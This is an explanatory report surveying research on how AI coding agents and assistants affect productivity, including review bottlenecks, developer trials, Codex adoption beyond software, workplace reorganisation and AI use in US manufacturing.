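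The firms adopted AI at different times, so the researchers could compare early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all. Suppose one firm starts using an agent in June and another waits until December. If output grows by 25% at the first firm between spring and autumn and by 5% at the second, the estimated effect is 20 percentage points.

This method works only if the two firms would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Chen and Stratton think that's plausible, because security checks, legal approval and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. But a firm that expects to grow quickly might hurry its purchase through. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by using the timing of GitHub's contract reviews, although it studies hiring rather than output.

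Chen and Stratton separate assistants, which suggest code while a programmer works, from agents. They revised their paper in November with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports the new results, which cover 445 million events at 655 firms.

| Outcome | Assistants, August version | Agents, August version | Agents, November version |
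|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% | +44% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +9% | +20% | – |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +5%, not significant | +23% | +36% |
| Finished tasks | Small, not significant | Not significant, at most +12% | +14%, borderline |

A task counts as finished once its code is in use. Programmers might have taken on bigger tasks after adopting AI, which would make a simple count of finished tasks misleading. To check, the researchers predicted how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

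The November estimate for finished tasks is higher than the maximum in the August version. Agents improved between March and August 2026, so the effect may really have grown, but the set of firms also changed. In both versions, finished tasks rose at most about half as much as pull requests.

### Why code review holds work back

Before a firm releases new code, another engineer usually reads it and asks for corrections. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, changes waited longer for a reviewer, reviews took longer, reviewers commented more, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In the November version, the time from submission to approval rose by 56%.

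Firms were receiving 36% more pull requests and taking 56% longer over each. If approvals kept pace with submissions over time, about twice as many changes would be under review at any moment (1.36 × 1.56 ≈ 2.1).

Chen and Stratton explain the results with a model in which AI affects both how fast engineers write code and how good that code is. If the code gets worse, each change needs more review. Engineers must then shift time from writing to reviewing, which uses up part of the time they saved.

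In an invented example, a team has 300 hours a week, and each change takes two hours to write and one hour to review. An agent cuts the writing time to 1 hour 20 minutes.

| Situation | Review time per change | Hours writing | Hours reviewing | Changes finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 1 hour | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Agent writes code of the same quality | 1 hour | 171 | 129 | 129 |
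| Agent's code needs more review | 1 hour 15 minutes | 155 | 145 | 116 |
| Agent's code needs more review, but nobody switches to reviewing | 1 hour 15 minutes | 200 | 100 | 80 |

In the last row, the team writes 150 changes a week but finishes only 80, fewer than before it had the agent. The third row is closer to what the researchers found. Writing time falls by 23% there and reviewing time rises by 45%, while Woodruff reports estimates of a 23% fall and a 43% rise for the real firms.

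Firms can't easily fix this by hiring reviewers, because 83% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. AI could do more, but although 79% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing. The extra care may have been worthwhile, since bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, but Woodruff points out that bug reports are a poor measure of serious failures.

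Chen and Stratton also used the model to simulate the next five years. If review stays at its current speed, software output rises 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises 341%. Both figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but the difference suggests firms now have more to gain from faster review than from faster coding.

Programmers also report a shortage of review capacity. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 45% of whom called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor sells AI review tools, so it had an interest in that answer. Almost half of respondents said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the agents' own code. That would clear the review backlog, but only 26%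 were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human ones.

### From lines of code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many of today's apparent non-adopters may be using AI privately.

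The table shows the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage of production | Output after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

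Seventeen times as much code led to only 30% more releases, which are packaged versions of the software that people can install. The release count may understate the gain if each release now contains more features, and the researchers had only indirect evidence on quality.

Their explanation is that extra code can't easily replace the human effort needed at later stages. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if more of one input can't make up at all for a shortage of another. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. If the human effort at a stage stays the same, this gives:

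growth at the next stage = (θ × A⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here, A is how many times larger the output of the earlier stage has become, and θ is how much the next stage depends on that output. If θ is one half, twice as much code raises output at the next stage by 21%. Ten times as much code, or even an unlimited amount, raises it by only 26%, because people still have to do the rest of the work.

The formula probably exaggerates the limit, since people can move to the stage causing the delay, as they did at Chen and Stratton's firms. The formula also implies that where a tool helps matters as much as how good it is, so a modest tool for preparing releases could add more finished software than an excellent one for writing code.

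The two studies differ widely on how much extra code people write. Chen and Stratton measured whole firms, including engineers who barely used the new tools, while Demirer and colleagues followed individual adopters and added up the effects of three generations of tools. People may also adopt an agent just as they begin a big project. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule that out by matching on earlier activity and running the same test on coding tools without AI.

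More software doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found a broad increase in new apps since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be bad, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies build for themselves, where some of the largest benefits could be.

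### METR's trials of experienced developers

The best-known evidence that AI doesn't help programmers is now out of date. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, with each task randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less among the new recruits. Neither result is statistically significant. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

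By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks from the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most, and METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

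METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

### Support, writing and office work

Researchers have also measured gains in other jobs, mostly with older tools. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant in 2020 and 2021. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and workers with access to it resolved 15% more problems an hour.

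In 2023, Noy and Zhang published an experiment in which 453 university-educated professionals did short writing tasks suited to their occupations. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher in quality. These gains are large, but the tasks were self-contained, whereas a real press release might need a manager's approval and facts from several departments.

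Dillon and colleagues (2025) gave AI tools in everyday office software to a random half of several thousand workers at dozens of large firms. Workers with the tool spent less time on email and seemed to finish documents somewhat faster, but their time in meetings didn't change significantly. People could change how they handled their own email, but they couldn't shorten a meeting without their colleagues' agreement. This resembles the bottleneck in software, where one person's faster work has to wait for someone else.

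The table sets these results beside those for software.

| Work | AI tool | What researchers measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Suggested replies, 2020–2021 | Problems resolved per hour | +15% |
| Professional writing | ChatGPT, early 2023 | Time per task | −40% |
| Office work | Assistant in email and documents, 2023–2024 | Time on email and in meetings | Less on email, no clear change in meetings |
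| Software | Coding agents, to August 2026 | Lines of code | +44% |
| Software | Coding agents, to August 2026 | Finished tasks | +14%, borderline |

Programmers and customer support workers gain nearly the same amount from AI when we compare tasks finished with problems resolved, even though the support workers had a tool several years older. Programmers seem to gain about three times as much if we count their lines of code instead, but finished tasks are the fairer comparison because a resolved problem is close to the final product of customer support, while a line of code is only a small part of a piece of software.

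That doesn't prove the professions gain equally. The support study measured output per hour among workers with access to the tool, while the software study measured output across whole firms. We also don't know how much a current agent would help a support worker. Ranking the professions would require trials that gave comparable tools to, say, programmers, accountants and lawyers in the same year, then measured the value of the finished work per hour. Demirer and colleagues put most estimates of the gains in coding, law, consulting, writing and support at 15–50%, so these fields could rank in almost any order.

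### What workers say they gain

Surveys cover far more occupations than trials, but people are bad at judging how much time AI saves them. In METR's first trial, the developers thought afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them slower.

In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, the most useful survey for comparing professions, Suh and Oh (2026) asked 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 how AI had changed the hours each of their tasks took. Those who had used AI in the past week reported saving an average of 3.8% of their working time. About half reported almost no saving, and a few reported more than 20%.

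Professional and administrative workers reported the largest time savings, and manual and service workers the smallest. By task, workers reported saving the most time on problem-solving and data analysis (11.8%), followed by preparing educational materials (9.8%). This gives some support to the idea that technical work gains most, although a teaching task was close behind. These figures cover only the time workers believe they saved.

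Suh and Oh also asked people how much work they produced compared with before they used AI. Time saved and extra output were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.008. They conclude that workers mostly spent the saved time on leisure during the working day. That may well be right, but people's estimates of time and output contain a lot of error, which alone can hide a real link. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, often because they weren't used to the tools yet.

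A third approach is to ask AI models how long the work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI did this for 7,524 approved changes to OpenAI's Codex, whose code is public. By the models' estimates, one person's output for a day would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI in a small but growing share of cases. These changes had passed review, so they are better evidence than raw code. But several days' work can be approved on one day, and people who build a coding agent are probably unusually good at using one.

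### Novices, experts and employers

In most studies, less experienced workers gain more from AI. The newest and least skilled support workers improved most in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study, while the most experienced gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. Weaker writers gained most in Noy and Zhang's experiment. In Korea, time savings were about two percentage points smaller for every additional 20 years of experience. Demirer and colleagues also found larger effects among less active developers, although these developers aren't necessarily beginners.

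Even so, AI may not narrow the gap between novices and experts overall, because they may not use it equally. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* argues that skilled and experienced people may be more likely to adopt AI, which could widen inequality even though trials tend to show it narrowing. For example, if AI makes novices 30% more productive but only 20% of them use it, the average novice gains 6%. If it makes experts 10% more productive and 80% of them use it, the average expert gains 8%.

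Coding agents may also favour experts in a way these trials couldn't detect. When review is the bottleneck, firms are short of people who know their code well enough to approve changes to it. Employers then need these experts more, even if they don't become much faster themselves.

The earlier AI assistants, at least, haven't freed ordinary engineers for more interesting work. In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton sorted about 17 million tasks from 500 firms. Before AI, 54% of an engineer's tasks relied on coding and needed little knowledge of the company. Adopting AI raised that share by one percentage point. These tasks also call for less planning and teamwork, so engineers may get fewer chances to show the skills that lead to promotion.

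Whether workers or employers benefit from the time saved depends partly on who decides what to do with it. The Korean workers seem to have kept much of it. But researchers from the University of California, Berkeley found that employees at one US technology company took on more tasks and worked faster, according to Scientific American. Employers gain from that only if the extra work is worth more than the AI costs. If an engineer costs a firm $200,000 a year and produces 14% more, the extra work is worth roughly $28,000, so the firm loses money if the agent costs more than that.

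There is little evidence that AI has raised workers' pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, combined surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers with official pay records. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings in any of the 11 occupations they covered, which included software developers, accountants and teachers. The study predates the widespread use of coding agents, so programmers' pay could have changed since. Chen and Stratton studied firms that use agents, but they measured code, finished work and employment rather than pay. They found no significant effect on employment.

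## Is agent use spreading to other office work, and what slows it?

Between August 2025 and June 2026, the number of people using OpenAI's agent, Codex, grew faster outside software than among programmers. But the number outside software was close to zero at the start, and the clearest case of lawyers and recruiters switching to agents is at OpenAI itself. Other companies have been slower. Someone has to give an agent access to the right files, check its output and change how people work together, and the staff who could help often have reasons not to.

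### Who uses Codex

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex usage records, provides the strongest evidence that software's lead could be temporary. OpenAI employed or paid all six researchers. The company released Codex in April 2025 as a coding agent that people ran by typing commands, but people now also use it for work such as drafting documents and analysing data. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026.

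To find out whether the new users were programmers, the researchers used a classifier to label each request as software development, other work or personal use. They then grouped each person by their most common type of request over 30 days. In a check on a small sample of OpenAI employees, the classifier put over 90% of engineers among the developers and over 90% of sales staff among the other workers.

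Non-developers were the fastest-growing group. From August 2025 to early June 2026, their number rose 137-fold on individual accounts and 189-fold on organisational accounts, according to OpenAI's summary of the study. The organisational increase is equivalent to doubling about every six weeks.

These multiples are less impressive than they sound because they can start from a very small number of users. A company of 10,000 people would have matched the growth rate by going from one non-developer on Codex in August 2025 to 189 in June 2026, about 2% of its staff. "Non-developer" also includes people who use Codex mainly for hobbies or their own finances. The researchers sorted people by their requests in the 30 days to 11 June 2026, so anyone who tried Codex in August 2025 but stopped by the spring may be missing from the starting count. That would exaggerate growth among both developers and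 non-developers.

During this period, OpenAI also released Codex desktop apps for Mac and Windows and opened Codex to people on its free plan. Some of the growth therefore came from making Codex easier to get, which is real diffusion but a one-time gain.

By June 2026, use differed enormously between individual customers, organisations and OpenAI's own staff.

| Measure | Individual accounts | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
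|---|---|---|---|
| Active users of ChatGPT or Codex who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of the tokens both products generated | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once in a week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill in a week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

A skill is a saved set of instructions that an agent can reuse, such as a team's rules for laying out its monthly report.

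In organisations, the average Codex user generated about ten times as many tokens in Codex as the average active user generated in ChatGPT. Among individual customers, the figure was about twenty times or more.

### Average workers and total tokens

In the organisations for which Johnston and colleagues had good job-title data, Codex produced 26.8% of tokens for the average engineer, 15.2% for the average data and analytics worker, and only 1.9% for the average legal worker. But when they added up all the tokens in each profession, Codex's share was 88.3% for engineers and 17.6% for legal workers.

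Both sets of figures are right, because a few people do most of the agent work. Suppose a group of firms has 100 lawyers. Ninety-eight of them generate 10,000 tokens each, all in ChatGPT, and the other two generate 110,000 tokens each, 95% in Codex. The average lawyer's Codex share is only 1.9%, because 98 of the 100 lawyers have a share of zero. But the two heavy users generate 209,000 of the group's 1.2 million tokens in Codex, which is 17.4% of the total and very close to the real figure.

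Engineers are about 14 times as far along as legal workers in using agents when measured by the average, but only five times when measured by the total. The total better reflects how OpenAI's computers are used, while the average better shows whether lawyers in general have changed how they work, and for now they mostly haven't.

Legal work in June 2026 could be at an earlier stage of the same process. The average engineer's share had quintupled since the start of the year, so it was about 5% in January. If the legal share also quintupled every five months or so, it would reach about 10% in late November 2026 and nearly half by May 2027. This may not happen, because agents suit an engineer's work better for the reasons given earlier. Even if it did, it would fall well short of Suleyman's forecast for lawyers, since someone can use an agent for half of their AI tokens and still do most of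 their work without AI.

Within organisations, Codex's share of tokens rose at every level of seniority. Executives and managers used it more for documents and other written material, while early-career workers used it more to write code.

### Other workers, but often software tasks

When an agent spreads to a new profession, people there may still use it for software work. Among individual customers, organisations and OpenAI's staff, the most common requests to Codex concerned software. They included writing and checking code, managing repositories and setting up applications. Outside OpenAI, however, people in sales, marketing and recruiting used Codex heavily for documents and similar material.

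OpenAI's finance and business operations team used Codex most for documents, analysis and other knowledge work, but engineering and coding made up over a quarter of Codex use across OpenAI's business functions. OpenAI presents the technical work as people doing tasks that used to require a technical colleague. It also means that agent use can spread quickly among accountants while they hand over much less accounting than their overall use suggests.

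### How OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters switched

OpenAI's staff shifted to Codex in about a year. Through August 2025, the average employee generated less than 10% of their tokens in Codex. The average engineer was generating more than half of their tokens there by December and more than 90% by March 2026.

Legal and recruiting staff started using Codex much later but then adopted it faster. In January 2026, it accounted for close to none of their tokens. Its share rose gradually to about 20% by early April, then jumped to about 75% within a month. By June, it was above 85% for the average lawyer or recruiter. The median legal employee was also generating 13 times as many tokens across ChatGPT and Codex as in November 2025, compared with 27 times in engineering and 32 times in customer support.

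The jump in April is the best reason to think other professions could catch up quickly. These lawyers and recruiters didn't need to repeat the engineers' experiments, because by then the tools were better and many colleagues knew how to use them. However, OpenAI was also running a company-wide effort to get staff to use Codex, with training sessions and regular feedback. The product, the training and the pressure from management all changed at about the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

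A share of tokens is also a poor measure of how much work people hand over. A lawyer who asks Codex the same questions they used to ask ChatGPT counts as having switched. In the week before 11 June, about 40% of exchanges with Codex involved no outside tool, so many of them may have been ordinary conversation.

A little evidence on output comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which found that the company processed more contracts and closed more sales per salesperson as its use of agents spread. But Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that its sales staff would probably have closed more deals anyway.

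### Why other firms may not follow

Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI is an unusually favourable place for agents. Its staff face no limits on how much AI they use, know the models well and share tips, and management wants them to use agents. Many of them work on tasks closely related to the systems OpenAI is building. A law firm that pays for every token, by contrast, has to decide whether a draft is worth the price, and its lawyers can't ask the people who built the tool why it failed.

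The researchers nevertheless think OpenAI's use of agents shows how other organisations will use them. In the second half of 2025, its staff used agents much as outside organisations did in June 2026, with engineers well ahead of everyone else. If other organisations are only six months to a year behind, most of their departments would start to use mainly agents sometime in 2027.

They support this by pointing out that everyone has access to the same models, yet people use them differently from place to place. The differences must therefore come from circumstances that employers can change, such as access to files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and arrangements for reviewing the output.

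This argument is reasonable but leaves out differences in how keen employees are on AI. Unlike an insurer's claims department, OpenAI recruits staff who are keen on it. Bick and colleagues found that people who do similar work differ greatly in how much they use AI, so the same budget and training would probably produce a smaller change at the insurer.

Most Codex users outside OpenAI still run only one agent at a time. Nearly 29% of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more at once at some point in a single week, whereas about two-thirds of users in other organisations never ran two. Even at OpenAI, the median employee's agents worked for only 2.5 hours on 11 June, while the top 1% of employees got about 71 hours of agent work a day by running several at once.

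### What Anthropic's customers report

Interviews with companies show more about the obstacles than token counts can. Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude and published the results in November 2026 as *Working with AI*, which has the same title as the earlier study of Microsoft's Copilot. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies ranged from AI start-ups to century-old manufacturers and included law firms, hedge funds, publishers and trucking companies.

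The interviews are useful for finding out what kinds of problem come up, but they can't show how common those problems are across the economy, because Anthropic chose the companies for variety. All of the companies had already bought Claude, which leaves out firms that looked at AI and decided against it. Anthropic held 66 interviews at 58 companies, so it heard from only one person at most of them, and a manager's account of why colleagues resist a tool may differ from the colleagues' own.

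At some companies, managers chose a process to automate and brought in an agent to do it. One company deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules. To set up such an agent, managers need help from employees who know the work, including its unwritten exceptions. Those employees may fear that they are helping to replace themselves, and in some companies they resisted.

They also worried about surveillance, with some justification. Supervisors used AI-generated reports on workloads and error rates to ask employees in real time why their efficiency had dropped, according to *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (发现明日产品的, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

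Elsewhere, employees experimented for themselves. This avoids the problem of unwilling experts, but the results may never reach anyone else. An executive at one company found that staff wouldn't say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. Their silence is sensible, because the gains mostly go to the company. Among the uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while only 7% directly benefited employees and 1% gave them more rest.

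If employees expect their employer to take the time they save, they will keep their best uses of AI hidden, and their company can't teach those uses to the rest of the department. This fits what Suh and Oh found in Korea, where workers seemed to keep most of the time they saved. It also suggests that surveys of managers understate how much their staff use AI.

Enthusiasts caused a different problem by making more work for their colleagues. One employee sent the IT team seven pages of instructions written with Claude, and others used it to email the whole company. Such messages take seconds to produce but perhaps ten minutes or more to understand. At another firm, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast used outdated assumptions. As with code review, AI sped up producing the work but gave colleagues more to read and check.

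### Reorganising work around agents

Companies said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs. Some broadened a person's role to cover a whole process. Others moved staff to bottlenecks, such as reviewing code, making judgments about sales and deciding strategy.

Removing handoffs between departments can save more time than speeding up each task. Suppose a contract passes through sales, legal and finance, waiting two days at each desk before someone spends an hour on it. This takes six days and three hours. If AI halves everyone's working time, it still takes six days and an hour and a half. If one person can handle all three steps with an agent's help, and only unusual contracts go to the specialists, most contracts could be ready the same day.

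But making that change is much harder than buying a licence. Someone has to decide which contracts count as unusual, who takes the blame for a bad one, and what the finance team does instead. Johnston and colleagues compare this to factories' switch to electric motors. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and changed nothing else, and the larger gains came only when they rearranged the factory around small motors. They think offices might adapt faster, because trying out a new way of working with an agent costs far less than rebuilding a plant. Experiments do seem cheaper, but agreeing on who is responsible for what could take as long as it ever did.

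Changes to hiring were easier for companies to make. Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two companies described laying someone off because they had eliminated the position. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, reports that most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. The company with the document-checking agent cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Nine companies also cut back on outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services. But ten companies hired more people because of AI, mainly to introduce the tools.

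Doing without junior staff could slow the spread of AI later. One company concluded that it didn't need junior analysts because executives could query its databases with AI's help. Neely objects that juniors learn what to question in the results by writing and defending those queries. If agents need experienced people to check their work, a firm that stops training such people will eventually run short of them. Some law firms are trying to avoid this by having junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together, so the juniors still develop judgment.

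### Non-programmers who build software

Many of the employees' own experiments involved writing software. A former airport operations manager built a system for tracking vehicles. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, with no programming experience, built a program to monitor filtration rates. People like these sometimes didn't know the language they were using was called Python until Claude told them.

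Anthropic's researchers could categorise about 100 examples of software that companies had built with AI. Of these, 80% automated work that people had been doing by hand, such as updating spreadsheets, drafting meeting notes or chasing up documents, and 20% replaced existing software. This is some of the best available evidence that AI coding helps with other kinds of office work. However, the examples come from people whom Anthropic had asked about their successes with AI, among other things, and nobody measured how much time the programs saved.

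Usage records sort requests by task, so programs like these add to software's share. Agents could therefore spread widely among inspectors, clerks and salespeople while software's recorded share of AI use stayed the same or rose.

Somebody has to maintain a program after it is built. When the accounting system changes or the inspector leaves, a company may find that it relies on code nobody understands. The operations director of a large law firm wanted to build a recruitment dashboard with AI but dropped the idea after working out the costs. Professional programmers have repositories, tests and colleagues to help them maintain code. Most office departments would have to acquire these, or persuade the IT department to take on hundreds of small programs it didn't write.

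Knowing the subject helps with part of this. In its own research on agentic coding, which Johnston and colleagues cite, Anthropic argues that delegating to agents makes expertise in a field more valuable, because somebody has to supervise and check the work. The inspector can tell at a glance whether a filtration rate looks wrong, which a programmer couldn't, but might not notice that the program stores its data where anyone can delete it.

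### Permission and support inside large companies

Large companies often banned ChatGPT at first. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes legal departments telling staff not to use it on company networks while task forces worked out a policy. Managers had heard that the models made things up, and they feared that confidential data their staff typed in could appear in an answer to a competitor.

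Armstrong and Shah's team interviewed AI leaders at more than 20 companies between 2023 and 2025, and held events with people from more than 50. Most of the companies were large, established firms, and the interviewees were often managers rather than the people whose jobs had changed. Google helped fund the work. Much of the research took place before agents worked well, so the report is a better guide to how big organisations deal with AI than to how they use agents now.

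The researchers studied health care, retail, finance and manufacturing separately, because they expected adoption to differ between industries. The details did differ, but companies in all four had brought in AI to deal with similar problems:

- Simple, nearly routine tasks kept piling up and took time from more valuable work.
- People had to consult experts from several departments before they could finish a document or product. The companies hoped that AI could predict what each expert would say from what that person had produced before.
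- New staff took a long time to become good at complex work.

AI can predict an expert's answer only if the expert has written down enough of their reasoning. This limit applies equally to banks and hospitals, and might explain why two companies in the same industry could get very different results from the same tool.

Projects that had grown beyond a trial addressed a problem the company had been trying to solve before generative AI, combined AI with other technology, and often had the support of experts close to the work. Companies that start with the tool and then look for a use for it are therefore likely to end up with many trials that don't grow. Experts' resistance at some of Anthropic's customers is also more serious because managers need their support and can't simply go around them.

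Experts' willingness to cooperate may depend on what they get in return. Across the companies, Armstrong and Shah saw workers move from doing tasks to supervising them, such as customer-service representatives who monitor a chatbot's conversations instead of talking to customers themselves. Supervising a machine can be a good job, as it is for airline pilots, or a dull and poorly paid one, as it is for many factory machine operators. A lawyer who expects to spend her days correcting an agent's paragraphs has little reason to help install it.

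### Context and attention

Even with everyone's support, an agent doing office work often has to use several systems. To settle an insurance claim, it might need the customer's emails, the policy database, a folder of photographs, the payment system and the fraud team's records. In Asplund's *Ops lead at Scale AI on using Claude Cowork & Codex*, an anonymous operations lead at Scale AI said that agents become much less reliable beyond four or five connected systems. That is one person's experience, but it is consistent with simple arithmetic. If each connection works 95% of the time and they fail independently, a job that needs two systems succeeds 90% of the time, and one that needs six succeeds 74% of the time.

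Skills are one way to give agents more of the context they need. A company can write down once how it handles a disputed claim, and every employee's agent can then follow the same instructions. Between 1 March and 11 June 2026, the share of weekly Codex users who used a skill rose from 5.4% to 26.6%. Most of the increase came from skills that people wrote for themselves and skills packaged with connections to other software. But outside OpenAI, people used skills mainly for technical work, so skills haven't yet done much to help other departments catch up.

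Programmers faced the same difficulties not long ago. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025. They used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work. One said that writing out everything Claude didn't know about the team's code would take longer than doing the task. Respondents mostly delegated work that was easy to check or didn't matter much, then moved on to harder tasks as they came to trust Claude.

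A year later, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. That suggests limits on delegation can ease quickly, at least for programmers at an AI company. But people there now have more output than they can read. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many of them now build tools to keep track of the agents instead. An auditor who has to sign off a company's accounts has much less freedom than Anthropic's staff to leave output unread.

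## How far has AI reached manufacturing?

In February 2026, about 14% of US manufacturers used AI, compared with about 18% of all US firms. Factories around the world are installing more robots, but there is little evidence that new AI models are the reason.

Claims about AI in factories often mix up three technologies. At a company that makes car seats, purchasing staff might use a generative AI chatbot to write to suppliers. A camera on the production line might use machine learning to spot crooked stitching. A robot might use a new AI model to pick up fabric it has never handled before, instead of repeating a programmed movement. These technologies will probably spread at very different speeds, because the chatbot needs only a subscription, while the camera needs data from the line and the robot needs new equipment.

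### In manufacturers' offices

The 14% figure comes from the Census Bureau's survey, which counts AI use in any part of a business. *AI Adoption in US Manufacturing Has Quadrupled Since 2023*, an analysis of the results by the vendor Digit Software, puts the manufacturing rate at 13.9% in February 2026. The national rate that month was between 17.5% and 18.2%, according to Kent Applied, and had reached 25.0% by 1 November. If manufacturers' adoption rose in proportion, their rate would now be about 19%. The gap between the manufacturing and national rates could be a few points larger or smaller, because the Bureau's estimates for single sectors have standard errors of one to three percentage points, as EIG notes.

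Digit Software's claim of rapid growth is less convincing because it compares the 13.9% with 1.8% in September 2023, when the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. However, manufacturers' rate was about half the national rate under the old question and is about three-quarters of it under the new one. Manufacturers may have been catching up, or much of their AI use may be in office work, which the old question didn't cover.

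Manufacturing workers seem to use generative AI about as much as other workers. In spring 2026, 47.7% of them used it for their jobs, compared with 45% of all workers, according to FRED. The series is noisy, since the manufacturing rate appeared to fall from 35% to 25% in one quarter of 2024. It also doesn't separate engineers and office staff from people who operate machines. The survey is online, so it may reach office staff more easily.

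The two results are compatible because the Census rate counts a small workshop the same as a large carmaker. Neither figure shows that AI has reached the production line, and production was among the least common uses of AI in the Bureau's survey of all industries.

### On the production line

The most detailed evidence on production comes from a compulsory Census survey of about 28,500 US plants in 2021. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.8% of plants used some form of AI. The survey asked plant managers about six functions, including quality control, equipment maintenance and production scheduling, and about specific technologies such as machine vision, which interprets images from cameras.

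This doesn't mean AI use fell between 2021 and 2026. The 2021 survey covered plants rather than firms, many of them large. Managers were also more likely to remember a camera system when asked about machine vision than when asked about AI in general.

Most plants that used AI relied on it for only a little of their work. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an adoption rate of only about 8% after adjusting for how much plants relied on AI. Since 91% of plants kept at least some information in digital form, a lack of digital records wasn't the main reason for the low rate. About 65% already used predictive analytics, which forecasts things such as sales or breakdowns from past data but doesn't learn by itself.

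These figures are five years old and predate ChatGPT, so industrial machine learning could be much more common now. But they show that factories had access to useful AI well before the current boom, and that most hadn't adopted it.

### The early loss and the recovery

Plants that adopted AI tended to become less productive at first. McElheran and colleagues combined the 2021 survey with a second dataset on about 55,000 manufacturing firms, which they followed from 2012. They measured productivity as output for a given amount of labour, equipment and other inputs, and estimated how it changed when AI use rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much AI use differs between plants.

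| Comparison | Difference in productivity |
|---|---|
| Plants with more and less AI in 2021, adjusted for size, management, equipment and other differences | −1.33% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About −2% |
| Plants that used more AI only because they had the expertise | About −44% |

The 44% figure applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise, about 3% of the sample. Plants that expect large gains from AI will probably adopt it anyway, which makes AI look better than it is. To correct for this, the researchers used managers' answers about whether a lack of AI expertise was holding their plant back, and assumed that expertise affected productivity only by leading the plant to use more AI. The plants covered by the estimate were 60% less likely than average to be highly digitised, so they may have had poor data for the AI to learn from.

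Even for those plants, 44% is probably too high. Having the expertise raised AI use by only about 8%, so the method turns a small difference in productivity into a very large estimate and magnifies any flaw in the assumption. The researchers tested the assumption on two groups of plants where expertise didn't lead to more AI use. In those groups, expertise had no clear link with productivity either, as expected if the assumption were right. The losses of 1–2% are a better guide to the typical plant, and all three methods show that productivity fell.

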